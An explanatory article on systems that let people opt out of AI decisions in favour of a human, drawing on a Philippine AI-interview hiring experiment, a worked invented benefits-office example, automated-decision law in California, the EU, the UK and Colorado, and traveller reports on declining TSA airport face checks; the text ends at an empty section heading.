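# Two-track decision systems: what happens when people can opt out of AI decisions

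## What is a two-track system, and how does opting out differ from an appeal?

In 2025 a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines let some applicants choose between an interview with a human recruiter and one with an AI voice agent. The recruiters interviewed applicants by phone or at one of the firm's offices. The AI interviews took place by phone, began with a disclosure that the interviewer was an AI, and followed the same guide the recruiters used. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the arrangement, which was one part of a large hiring experiment.

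In a two-track system, AI makes a certain kind of decision for some people, humans make the same kind of decision for others, and each person has a say in who decides. People who remain on the AI track are called stayers, and those who opt out to the human track are called leavers. US airports run something like this for face checks, and some laws on automated decisions give people a right to human involvement.

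An institution may offer two tracks for only one stage of a process, so someone who opts out of "the AI" may be opting out of less than they think. In the Philippine case, only the interview ran on two tracks. A human recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the applicant's test scores and made the hiring decision, whether an AI or a person had asked the questions, and the applicants knew this.

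### Four ways for a case to reach a human

An opt-out is a request, made before the decision, for a human to decide instead of the AI. If a person makes no request, the AI decides. People have to choose without knowing what the AI would decide, and usually without knowing how good the human's decisions are.

An opt-in system reverses the default, so a human decides unless the person asks for AI. Both systems offer the same two options, and people with a firm preference would choose the same one under either. But many people have no firm preference, and for them the default can determine whether a human or AI decides.

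In an appeal, a person asks for a human to review a decision that an AI has made. In 1970, Albert Hirschman introduced the terms "exit" for leaving an organisation that lets you down and "voice" for complaining to it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, describe opting out as a form of exit and appealing as a form of voice.

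People appeal after seeing the result, and hardly anyone contests a result in their favour, so appeals expose wrongful refusals but rarely wrongful approvals. The reviewer of an appeal also starts from the system's answer, whereas a person deciding a case after an opt-out can start without one. The UK parliament's human rights committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds a condition from engineering, that reviewers need real permission to disagree and the practical power to act on their disagreement in the time available. There is reason to doubt that reviewers generally meet these conditions. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, which concluded that the policies often assume people can do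 checking that, on the evidence, they cannot do reliably.

Job seekers seem to care about both opting out and appealing. Wang and colleagues showed 1,919 US job seekers pairs of hypothetical hiring systems with randomly varied features and asked which they would rather face. Offering an opt-out raised the chance that a respondent picked a system by about 13 percentage points, and offering an appeal raised it by about 16. These results probably overstate how much people value both options, because the choices were hypothetical and neither option involved any delay or effort. Respondents were told the share of qualified applicants that each system wrongly rejected, but not the error rate of the human who would decide if they opted out.

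In some systems, the AI or its operator decides which cases go to a human, and the individual has no say. These are not strictly two-track systems in the sense above, though they can look the same from the outside because software handles some cases and people handle others. The simplest technical version is selective prediction, in which a system can decline to decide a case in exchange for a fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.2 for a referral to a human. The system should then refer every case on which its estimated chance of error is above 20% and decide the rest. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces work on this trade-off between errors and rejections back to Chow in 1970. A later refinement, learning to defer, also accounts for human error. It sends a case to the expert when the expert is more likely than the system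 to be right, by enough to justify the expert's time.

Operators can also route cases by a simple rule. In one design that Wang and colleagues tested, the AI screens all applicants and a human chooses among those who pass, so no person reviews the AI's rejections.

It matters whether the AI or the individual sends a case to a human, because they have different information. Referral by the AI works only as well as the AI estimates its own error, and it can assign high confidence to a wrong decision about an unusual file. The person the file describes may know that it is unusual. But people also opt out for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as a dislike of talking to machines, and referral by the AI avoids spending human time on those cases.

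Both the opt-out and the appeal depend on people knowing that an AI is involved. Often they do not, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the report to which Crick was responding. This ignorance probably undermines the opt-out more, because someone who receives a refusal letter knows there is a decision to contest, while someone who could have opted out may get no sign that the chance has passed.

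### Why the default matters

The default is what happens to a person who does nothing. The AI decides by default when people can opt out of it, and a human decides by default when people have to opt in to AI. The terms come from older debates about consent, especially over medical records. A patient in the focus groups for *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients* described the opt-out version as "if I don't say anything, I want to allow access."

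Defaults can greatly change how many people consent. Ito and Nakamura (2025), in *Consent mechanisms and default effects in health information exchange in Japan*, surveyed 2,000 people about sharing their records between hospitals and clinics. The consent rate was 29.5% where sharing required active agreement and 95.0% where it went ahead unless the patient refused. About half of the respondents had concerns about the second arrangement, so not refusing did not reliably show that they approved of it.

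The effect does not always appear, however. In *Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients*, a randomised trial of home blood pressure monitoring, 33.9% of patients consented after an opt-in invitation and 37.5% after an opt-out one. With about 170 patients in each arm, chance could easily produce that gap. Patients in both arms still had to consent, so the invitations may have differed more in wording than in the consequence of not replying. If so, the word "opt-out" on a form does little by itself, and the effect depends on what happens to people who never reply.

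In AI decisions, the default tends to be the AI. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that both presented algorithmic assessment as the default. If an applicant to the Philippine firm had not chosen within a set time, an AI voice agent called, explained how it worked, and asked the applicant to choose then. The firm reasoned that most applicants had dealt with human recruiters and none with an AI interviewer, so trying it might make some of them less nervous. That is a sensible reason, but it also means that some applicants made their choice while already talking to the AI.

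A low opt-out rate is therefore hard to interpret. If 5% of people leave the AI track, the other 95% may trust the AI, or may not have read the letter.

### A human track that still uses AI

The human track may also use AI. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan using an AI's assessment of the customer's credit. This decision is partly automated, unlike a spam filter's, which is fully automated. The human in a partly automated decision may lack the time, context or skill to do more than rubber-stamp the computer's output, and may find it safer to follow the computer than to have to justify departing from it. The tendency to believe or follow computers is usually called automation bias.

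A person who opts out may get a caseworker's independent judgment, or only a caseworker's approval of the AI's recommendation. Suppose the caseworker sees the recommendation and follows it nine times in ten. Most of the time, a person who opts out will then get the decision they were trying to avoid, only later.

It is less clear whether people would object to this. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, found that participants were more likely to refuse every AI on offer when it would act on their behalf than when it would only advise them on the same task. Choosing help for yourself is quite different from having an official judge you, but the result suggests that some people's objection is to AI having the final say. They might accept a human track on which the human listens to the AI, but someone who thinks the AI misread their file would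 not. An office that offers an opt-out should say whether the human deciding the case will consult the AI.

### Two possible results, and only one that anyone sees

An AI and a caseworker might reach different results on the same claim for a welfare payment. Statisticians call the results that each would reach potential outcomes. Only one of them decides the claim, so the office sees only one result. If a claimant opts out and the caseworker approves her claim, the AI might have refused it, or it might have approved it in a tenth of the time. The office can't learn which from its ordinary work.

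An appeal is a partial exception, because the file contains both the AI's decision and a later human decision on the same question. But the reviewer has generally seen the AI's decision, so their answer may differ from the one a caseworker would have reached from scratch.

Nobody can compare the two results for one person, and comparing the people on each track can't show whether the track itself caused a difference in results, because people chose their track. Suppose applicants who chose an AI interviewer receive fewer job offers than applicants who chose a human. The AI may interview badly, or weaker applicants may have preferred the AI and would have received fewer offers whoever interviewed them. The offer rates look the same in either case. The second explanation is a selection effect, a difference that arises from who is in each group and not from how anyone treated them.

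Selection effects are likely when people choose their own track. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, applicants pick the method under which they expect to appear stronger, so their choice is related to the qualities the employer is trying to measure. The standard remedy is to assign some people at random. Random assignment is unrelated to ability, nerves or accent, so in large groups these even out, and any remaining difference between the groups comes from the interviewer. This is why the researchers in the hiring experiment also assigned some applicants at random to a human or to the AI.

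People can also select themselves out of a process. *Better Together* (2025) describes a study in which requiring applicants for technology jobs to record an interview for an AI to evaluate cut the share who continued with their application by about 53%. The best-qualified applicants and women were the most likely to drop out. An employer who looked only at the completed interviews would therefore see a weaker and more male set of candidates, even though the AI's scoring hadn't caused the difference. Those who dropped out could apply to another employer, but people claiming a state benefit usually can't go elsewhere. The opt-out matters more for them because their only alternatives to the AI are the office's own caseworker or no claim at all.

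### The benefits office

An invented example puts numbers on all this. The office does not exist, and its figures are round ones that make the arithmetic easy.

The office decides 10,000 benefit claims a month. An error is either refusing someone who is entitled or paying someone who is not. Group A makes 8,000 of the claims, and the AI errs on 5% of them. Group B makes the other 2,000. Half of these involve ordinary records, and the AI errs on 5% of them too. The other half involve unusual records, such as years of work abroad, a change of name, or income from a string of short jobs, and the AI errs on 35% of them. Caseworkers are slower and less consistent, but they err on 10% of claims in every group, including those with unusual records.

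| | Claims a month | AI error rate | Errors if the AI decides all | Errors if caseworkers decide all | Claimants who opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Group B, ordinary records | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Group B, unusual records | 1,000 | 35% | 350 | 100 | 800 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 8% | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

If the AI decided every claim, it would make 800 errors (8%), compared with 1,000 (10%) if caseworkers did. The AI is more accurate overall and on 9,000 of the claims, but much less accurate on the other 1,000.

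The AI's error rate for group B is 20%, four times the rate for group A. The gap comes entirely from who is in the group, since the AI is as accurate for group B claimants with ordinary records as it is for anyone in group A. The gap is still harmful, because the AI is bad at judging unusual records and everyone who has one is in group B.

The office now writes to claimants to say that the AI will decide their claims unless they ask for a caseworker. In group A, 400 people ask because they prefer dealing with a person. The AI would have erred on 5% of their claims, the same rate as for the rest of their group. In group B, 800 of the 1,000 people with unusual records ask, and nobody with an ordinary record does. The AI would have erred on 35% of those 800 claims, the same rate as for the 200 who don't ask. The strongest assumption in the example is that most of the people the AI serves badly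 can tell in advance that it will, perhaps from long experience of forms that don't fit them. The AI then decides 8,800 claims and the caseworkers decide 1,200.

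## Where does the law give people this choice?

The benefits office in the example offers claimants a caseworker voluntarily, and in most places the law wouldn't require it to. Laws on automated decisions more often give people something after the decision, such as an explanation or a human review. California comes closest to requiring a two-track system, but its rules give businesses several ways to avoid running one.

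### California: who has to offer an opt-out

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. The rules apply only to companies that meet at least one of three thresholds, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, gives as annual revenue of about $28 million, personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information. Government bodies are exempt, so a Californian benefits office would have no duty under these rules to offer anyone a caseworker.

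The rules apply to "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT), which is technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

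A company can therefore take its system outside the rules by having a qualified employee review each result. The test covers what the reviewer knows, does and has the authority to do, but not how often they depart from the AI, so a reviewer who nearly always agrees with it could still pass. The California Privacy Protection Agency's first definition, in its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human's decision. The law firm Manatt notes in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking* that the narrower final definition brings California closer to the European focus on fully automated decisions. The Philippine recruitment firm would probably not be covered even if it hired in California, because its recruiters reviewed each interview and made the hiring decisions themselves.

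The decision must also be "significant", meaning that it provides or denies someone financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Work includes hiring, pay, task assignments, promotion and dismissal. Education includes admission, diplomas and expulsion. Insurance and public benefits are not on the list.

A business that meets all these conditions must notify people when or before it collects the information it plans to feed to the AI. The notice has to explain what the AI will decide, what kinds of information affect its output, how to opt out, and how the business will decide the case of someone who does. People often don't know an AI is involved, and the notice should help with that. But it doesn't have to include error rates for the AI or for the alternative, so people still have to guess which track would serve them better.

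Opting out must be easy. The business has to provide at least two ways to do it, including a clearly labelled link if it deals with people online. A cookie banner doesn't count as one of them. The business may not make people create an account or verify their identity first, and it may not retaliate against people who opt out. It must generally wait 12 months before asking them to opt back in.

### What happens to the data after an opt-out

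If an opt-out request arrives before the AI starts processing the person's information, the business must not start. If it arrives later, the business must stop as soon as feasible, and within 15 business days, and must tell its service providers and contractors to stop too. These duties, set by the California Privacy Protection Agency, do not include deleting the information or reversing an earlier decision. An online lender can decide in seconds, so for many applicants the only useful time to opt out is when they see the notice.

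The ban applies to processing the person's information with the AI, and it has no exception for output that the business never uses. On a plain reading, it therefore prohibits shadow scoring, which means running the AI on the cases of people who opt out and setting the output aside, to learn how the AI would have done.

A company could reply that software counts as ADMT only while it replaces human decision-making, which it doesn't do if nobody uses its output. But by the same argument, the company could use the software to advise the employee who decides the cases of people who opted out, since that employee's involvement would also take the software outside the definition. The software might then still influence decisions about people who opted out to avoid it. Compliance is not due until January, so no enforcement case has settled the question.

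### How a business can offer an appeal instead

A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision to a human who has the authority to overturn it.

1. It appoints a reviewer who knows how to interpret the AI's output and has the authority to change the decision.
2. In the notice, it replaces the instructions for opting out with instructions for appealing. People then learn in advance that they can contest the AI's decision but can't avoid it.
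3. The AI decides.
4. A person who objects sends in an appeal, with any supporting information, by a method that must be easy and take few steps.
5. The reviewer considers what the person sent, analyses the AI's output and any other relevant information, and upholds or changes the decision.

The rules therefore require the reviewer to look at the AI's answer, which makes it harder to reach an independent one. An appeal is also slightly more trouble to make than an opt-out, because the business has to verify the person's identity. Many businesses will probably still prefer to offer appeals, because these need human time only for people who contest a result, while opt-outs need a complete alternative process for everyone who asks.

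A business can use AI for hiring or admissions without offering an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the AI solely to assess how well the person would perform, and if the AI works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A parallel exception covers AI used solely to allocate work or set pay. Neither exception covers decisions about promotion, demotion, suspension, dismissal, loans, housing or healthcare.

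The business has to say in its notice which exception it relies on, but the exception doesn't require an outside body to confirm that the AI works. The business must separately assess the risks of using AI for significant decisions. For systems already in use when the regulations took effect, that assessment is due by 31 December 2027, so an employer could rely on the hiring exception for a year before completing one.

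### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers public bodies as well as companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by EU or national law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

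The consent exception comes closest to a two-track system, though it is opt-in. Since consent has to be freely given, the organisation needs another route for people who refuse. Under the contract exception, a person can get the AI's decision first and ask for a human afterwards, so the human review is an appeal.

Lawyers long disputed whether the "right not to be subject" to a decision in Article 22 is a right to object or a prohibition. If it is a right to object, it works as an opt-out, and an organisation may let AI decide until somebody objects. If it is a prohibition, the organisation may not let AI decide unless an exception applies. The difference matters most for people who do nothing, since a right to object protects only those who use it. Europe's data protection authorities interpreted it as a prohibition in guidelines they finalised in 2018.

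The EU's Court of Justice agreed with them in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that treating only the lender's step as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the person would have to seek an explanation from a company that didn't know how the score had been worked out. On the older dispute, the court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

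Under SCHUFA, an organization can less easily avoid the law by putting a human at the end of the process. In California, a system falls outside the rules if a qualified employee reviews each result. Under SCHUFA, it also matters how much the outcome depends on the AI. A caseworker who follows the AI's recommendation nine times in ten may be drawing on it strongly enough for the recommendation to count as the decision.

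Running a human track can also weaken an organisation's legal position. In their guidelines, the authorities interpret "necessary for a contract" narrowly, so a company that already has staff deciding some people's cases would struggle to show that it needs AI to decide the rest. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. It would also reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

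The change may not survive. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed position on the package on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Three-way negotiations between the EU institutions come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). For now, Article 22 keeps its original wording.

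### The UK's move to safeguards afterwards

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, organisations can let AI alone make most significant decisions without meeting one of Article 22's three exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them put their case, have a human intervene and contest the decision. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

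The stricter approach still applies to decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. These decisions need either explicit consent or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. A decision on a disability benefit claim would usually fall into this category. For an ordinary loan or job application, British law now lets people appeal the decision instead.

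### Colorado and the US federal government

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

Colorado's new act covers more systems than California's rules do. It applies whenever an AI's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, so adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system. It also covers insurance and public benefits, though it may not bind a state benefits office, because the duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado".

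The act gives people less control beforehand. They must receive notice that an AI will influence the decision, but a prominent public posting is enough, and the section on consumer rights contains no opt-out. If the decision goes against them, they must receive an explanation within 30 days. They can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. California's rules have no equivalent of the ban on defaulting to the output, but the ban may be difficult to enforce, because the file looks the same whether the reviewer deferred to the AI or independently agreed with it.

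An older Colorado privacy law lets consumers opt out of profiling that contributes to significant decisions. It excludes people acting as employees or job applicants, and a company can refuse the request if a human was sufficiently involved.

It is uncertain how firmly the new act will apply in January. The state's attorney general was still consulting on draft rules in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported that enforcement was suspended because of a lawsuit that the AI company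 xAI began as a challenge to the 2024 law. But Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, still gave 1 January as the deadline. Both could be right, since a duty can take effect before anyone enforces it.

US federal agencies briefly had to offer an opt-out. In March 2024, the White House budget office told agencies to let people choose a human alternative, where practicable, when the use of AI affected their rights, with an exception for work such as detecting fraud. The memorandum that replaced this guidance in April 2025 dropped the requirement. For AI with a high impact on people, it instead requires testing, monitoring and, when appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal.

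### What each design leaves on record

| | Choice before the AI decides | Human involvement afterwards | Public benefits covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Opt-out, unless an exception applies | Appeal, if the business offers it in place of the opt-out | No |
| EU | Consent, where the organisation relies on it | Human intervention, or safeguards set by the authorising law | Yes |
| UK | Consent, for some decisions using sensitive data | Human intervention | Yes |
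| Colorado | None in the 2026 act | Review of adverse outcomes, where commercially reasonable | Yes, though perhaps not the state's own offices |
| US federal agencies | None required by the 2025 memorandum | Review and appeal, when appropriate | Yes, for federal programmes |

An opt-out splits people into two groups before the AI decides anything. At the end of the month, the benefits office has AI decisions on 8,800 claims and caseworkers' decisions on 1,200, and no claim has both. If the office offered an appeal instead, the AI would decide all 10,000 claims, and a human would also decide each one that a claimant contested. The appeals alone would still miss wrong payments, but the office could have caseworkers check a random sample of all 10,000 claims.

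Collecting that fuller record would mean more wrong decisions for claimants. The 1,200 people who would have opted out would get AI decisions. The AI would be wrong about 300 of them (20 of the 400 in group A and 280 of the 800 in group B), while caseworkers would have been wrong about 120. Appeals could correct the wrong refusals among the 300, but only for claimants who knew they could appeal, found the time and persuaded the reviewer.

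California's limits on processing widen the difference between the opt-out and the appeal for private companies. If a lender offers the opt-out and most applicants with unusual credit histories take it, the lender has no AI decisions on those who opted out and may not be allowed to produce any, even as a test. A competitor that offers only the appeal has an AI decision on file for every applicant.

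## Can people use the choice in practice? The case of US airport face checks

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the federal agency that screens passengers at US airports, photographs travellers at the checkpoint and uses software to compare their faces with their identity documents. Travellers can decline without filling in a form, and the officer already in front of them can check the document by eye instead. This should be one of the easiest opt-outs to use, but many travellers report that they didn't know they could decline, or that the officer took the photo before they could speak.

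### What happens at the checkpoint

*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) describes the process. The traveller presents a driving licence or passport, and the officer uses a device to photograph the traveller's face. Software turns the photo into a faceprint, which is a mathematical description of the face, and compares it with one made from the picture on the document. If the two are similar enough, the software verifies the traveller. If not, the officer may ask for another try, check the document by hand or order extra screening.

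A traveller must decline before the officer takes the photo. The officer, rather than the machine, then compares the traveller's face with the document. Under TSA's stated policy, this takes no longer and the traveller keeps their place in the queue. The document still goes through the machine. A few travellers told Buolamwini and colleagues that they didn't consider this a full opt-out, because the picture on the document is also biometric data.

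The human track is also the fallback when the software fails to match someone. A wrong refusal therefore usually delays the traveller by a few minutes, though it could make them miss a flight. The opposite error, accepting someone carrying another person's document, doesn't inconvenience the traveller and could let an impostor through.

### A second programme with the opposite default

TSA also runs PreCheck Touchless ID, an opt-in programme for members of PreCheck, its scheme for pre-approved travellers. The checkpoint device compares a face with the photo on one document, whereas Touchless ID searches for a face in a gallery of government-held photos of people due to travel through the airport that day. The chance of matching someone to the wrong person increases with the size of the gallery.

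People often confuse the two programs. *TSA's face scan is two programs* (van der Velde, 2026) traced one mix-up to a September 2026 guide to travellers' rights, which said the checkpoint cameras were at 65 airports. That is the number for Touchless ID, while the checkpoint cameras are at hundreds of airports. Someone who reads that face scans are for people who signed up could reasonably conclude that they have nothing to decline.

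Cudahy (2026), in *American Airlines to simplify one of TSA PreCheck Touchless ID's biggest hassles*, reported in July that the airline was preparing to make Touchless ID easier to join by letting passengers opt in when they check in for a flight. Airlines have a reason to make joining easy, because they can offer customers a quicker trip through security. Nobody seems to have a similar reason to make declining easy, and travellers still have to tell an officer at the front of the queue if they want to decline the checkpoint photo.

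### What the oversight board found

In May 2025 the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published a review, begun in 2019, of TSA's use of face recognition. TSA then had more than 2,100 face recognition devices at more than 250 airports and planned to expand to over 430 airports. The staff found that TSA did not consistently tell travellers about their right to decline. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the staff also stressed that taking part must remain optional.

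The review gave two kinds of evidence about accuracy. One came from laboratory tests of the software that compares a face with a document. Buolamwini and colleagues quote the results for the 2024 version, which failed to match West African people to their own pictures 0.21% of the time, the highest rate of any group and 1.09 times the average. That implies about 2,100 failures per million checks, against an average of about 1,900. Rates of wrongly matching two different people varied more between groups. The rate for West African women aged 65 and over was 5.36 times the rate for Central American males aged 12 to 20, though this ratio doesn't show how common such errors are.

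The other evidence came from airports, where the system succeeded with more than 99% of the travellers it processed. That figure excludes travellers who declined.

The board's staff also looked at the 97 complaints mentioning face recognition that travellers filed between May 2023 and February 2024, when TSA was receiving about 2,000 reports a day on all subjects. TSA's complaint system had no category for face recognition, so the staff did not take the low number as a sign that travellers were content. The period also ended before the programme was fully operational, when many airports did not yet have face checks.

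The staff recommended that TSA publish data on how much it uses the system and how well the system performs. TSA appears to have published no opt-out rate, so nobody outside the agency can tell what share of travellers decline, or whether that share differs between airports with and without clear signs.

### What travellers reported

The most detailed account of declining a face check is *Comply to Fly?*, from the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that wants TSA to halt the programme. Its lead author, Joy Buolamwini, founded the group. *Comply to Fly?* analyses 420 "scorecards" that the group asked travellers to fill in about their experience, covering 91 airports from March 2024 to June 2025.

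The respondents chose to take part after finding the survey on the group's website, on social media or in newsletters, often alongside material explaining that travellers can opt out. The largest numbers came from a few big airports, including Boston, where the group is based. The results can therefore show that certain problems occur, but not how common they are among travellers in general.

Only 4 of the 420 respondents said an officer had told them aloud about the choice. Many more, 187, saw a sign about opting out, but 90 of them still felt they had received no clear information about the programme. Selection bias probably affects the result about officers less than most of the other results. People who were told may have been less inclined to fill in a scorecard, but if officers routinely mentioned the choice, surely more than four respondents across 91 airports would have heard it.

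Of the 411 people who said whether they had asked to opt out, 237 (58%) had. That share is probably far higher than among ordinary travellers, because the group had been encouraging people to ask. Of the 237 who asked, 195 said they had succeeded, 13 couldn't tell, and 29, or about one in eight, said they had been unable to decline even though they knew enough to ask.

The other 174 gave these reasons for not asking:

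| Reason | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Did not know they could opt out | 83 |
| Officer scanned them before they had a chance | 48 |
| Uncomfortable asking, or afraid of the consequences | 35 |
| Simply did not ask | 8 |

At most 8 of the 174 people therefore seem to have known they had a choice, been able to use it and been content not to opt out. An airport that counted only opt-outs would record all 174 as having accepted the scan.

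Some respondents also described pressure from officers. Buolamwini and colleagues counted 56 who said an officer discouraged or coerced them after they asked to opt out, and 29 who said an officer told them it was too late. Another 23 said they were told something false, such as that the scan was mandatory or that the officer would call the police. The responses included 27 accounts of people being set aside for extra manual screening, which contributed to a missed flight in one case.

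How officers treated people who declined is less certain than the headlines suggest. In open-ended answers, 192 respondents described their treatment. Of these, 130 (about two-thirds) described it as negative and 64 said officers had been respectful, with two people reporting both. The press release, *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology* (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2025), reported this as 67% of travellers who decided to opt out. But the 192 are the people who chose to write about their treatment, and those whose requests went smoothly had less to say. Even if all 130 had asked to opt out, they would make up 55% of the 237 respondents who did.

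A similar slip affected the awareness figure. According to Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025), Buolamwini said that 74% of those surveyed did not know they could opt out. In the published results, 74% is the share who received no clear information about the programme at the airport, and 95 people, or 23%, mentioned not knowing they could opt out. Many of the rest had presumably learned that they could from another source, quite possibly the campaign.

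Two of the accounts come from Las Vegas in March 2025. One traveller asked to opt out, and the officer closed the lane, left them waiting for five minutes and spent another five examining their documents. The officer then suggested allowing the photo next time. The other traveller made the same request, and their officer replied, "That's fine, you just have to tell me." The airport and the policy were the same, so the difference was probably due to the officer.

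Anchorage Daily News' *You can say no to a TSA face scan* (2023) described how even a US senator, Jeff Merkley, had trouble declining while TSA was still testing the system. Respondents were more likely to report signs and clear information after March 2024 than before it, but officers were no more likely to mention the choice aloud.

### Is the check still voluntary?

In late 2026, travellers can use the choice in practice. Miller wrote in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (29 November 2026) that they can opt out, almost certainly without major repercussions. This is probably true of the typical case. Most people in the survey who asked to opt out succeeded, even though the survey probably overrepresented bad experiences.

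But the right to decline is not very secure, because it rests largely on TSA's own policy. White House guidance required agencies to offer a human alternative only until April 2025. In February 2025, the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, took its directive on face recognition off its website, and it did not tell the oversight board whether the directive still applied. As early as 2018, TSA set out a plan to make face recognition the default way of verifying travellers.

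Travellers can still opt out when face checks are the default, but some legislators expect TSA to remove that option. Merkley and others introduced a bill in May 2025 to restrict the programme, and a summary from Merkley's office said that TSA planned to "eventually make it mandatory", The Record reported. TSA still says publicly that travellers may decline. Congress has considered pausing the programme since 2023 but had not done so by the end of August 2026, according to The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional*.

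In *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*, Liang (2026) reported in September that TSA was introducing biometric e-gates. If a gate has no officer, a traveller who wants to decline the face check will first have to find an officer.

Travellers also lack information they need to choose well. In September 2026 the department's inspector general published a summary of an audit that found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' data. The detailed findings are classified (Cope and Ladun, 2026, *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding*), so a traveller worried about privacy cannot judge how serious the problem is.

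### Ignorance and friction decide who leaves

The 1,200 claimants who opted out at the benefits office all knew they could ask for a caseworker, and asking had no downside for them. The airport evidence suggests that a real office would do worse. If only a quarter of the people who would opt out learned that they could, 300 claimants would opt out instead of 1,200, and the opt-out rate would fall from 12% to 3%.

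Of the 900 people who now stay with the AI, 600 have unusual records. The AI gets 210 of their claims wrong, while caseworkers would have got 60 wrong. The other 300 are from group A, and the AI gets 15 of their claims wrong, compared with 30 for caseworkers. Poor notice therefore leads to 135 more wrong decisions a month, and nearly all the harm falls on the people with unusual records, who most needed a caseworker.

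This calculation assumes that ignorance is spread evenly, which it probably isn't. Declining a face check is easier for someone who has read about the right, speaks the officer's language, doesn't mind an argument and has arrived early. Thirty respondents mentioned time pressure, and some of them would have preferred to opt out but feared missing their flight. One traveller at LaGuardia pointed out that the signs were little use to anyone who couldn't read English or Spanish. These factors have little to do with how well the software recognises a face. If they largely determine who declines, the opt-out will do little to move people away from the AI where it works badly.

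### What a 99% success rate leaves out

The airport success rate covers only the travellers the system processed, so it doesn't show how well the system would have worked for those who declined. There are reasons to think it could have done better or worse with them.

Many people who decline probably have faces that the software would match without trouble. Nearly half of the survey's respondents (202) were concerned about privacy or how their data was handled, while only 38 raised concerns about the software's accuracy. People who leave for privacy reasons resemble the 400 leavers in group A, who simply preferred a person. But some travellers have a reason to decline that is tied to the software's errors. For example, a transgender traveller whose document shows an old picture may expect the software to fail and want to avoid the scrutiny that follows. When such a person opts out, a likely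 failure goes unrecorded, and this problem grows with the number of leavers.

If the software accepts an impostor carrying another person's passport, the check looks like a success unless somebody catches the mistake. An impostor who expects the software to reject them can also decline the photo and try the officer instead, so the opt-out could remove some of the cases that the software would have correctly refused.

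Laboratory tests avoid part of this problem because they use collections of photos, so their results don't depend on who agrees to a scan at an airport. But a system that does well in the laboratory may still perform poorly on the travellers who decline, under checkpoint lighting and with the documents they carry.

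## Who chooses the AI, and who chooses a human?

At airports, whether travellers decline a face check depends heavily on whether they know they can. The Philippine hiring experiment mostly avoids this problem, because the firm asked some applicants whether they wanted an AI or a human interviewer. Most chose the AI, and the minority who chose a human did slightly better on the firm's tests.

### The hiring experiment

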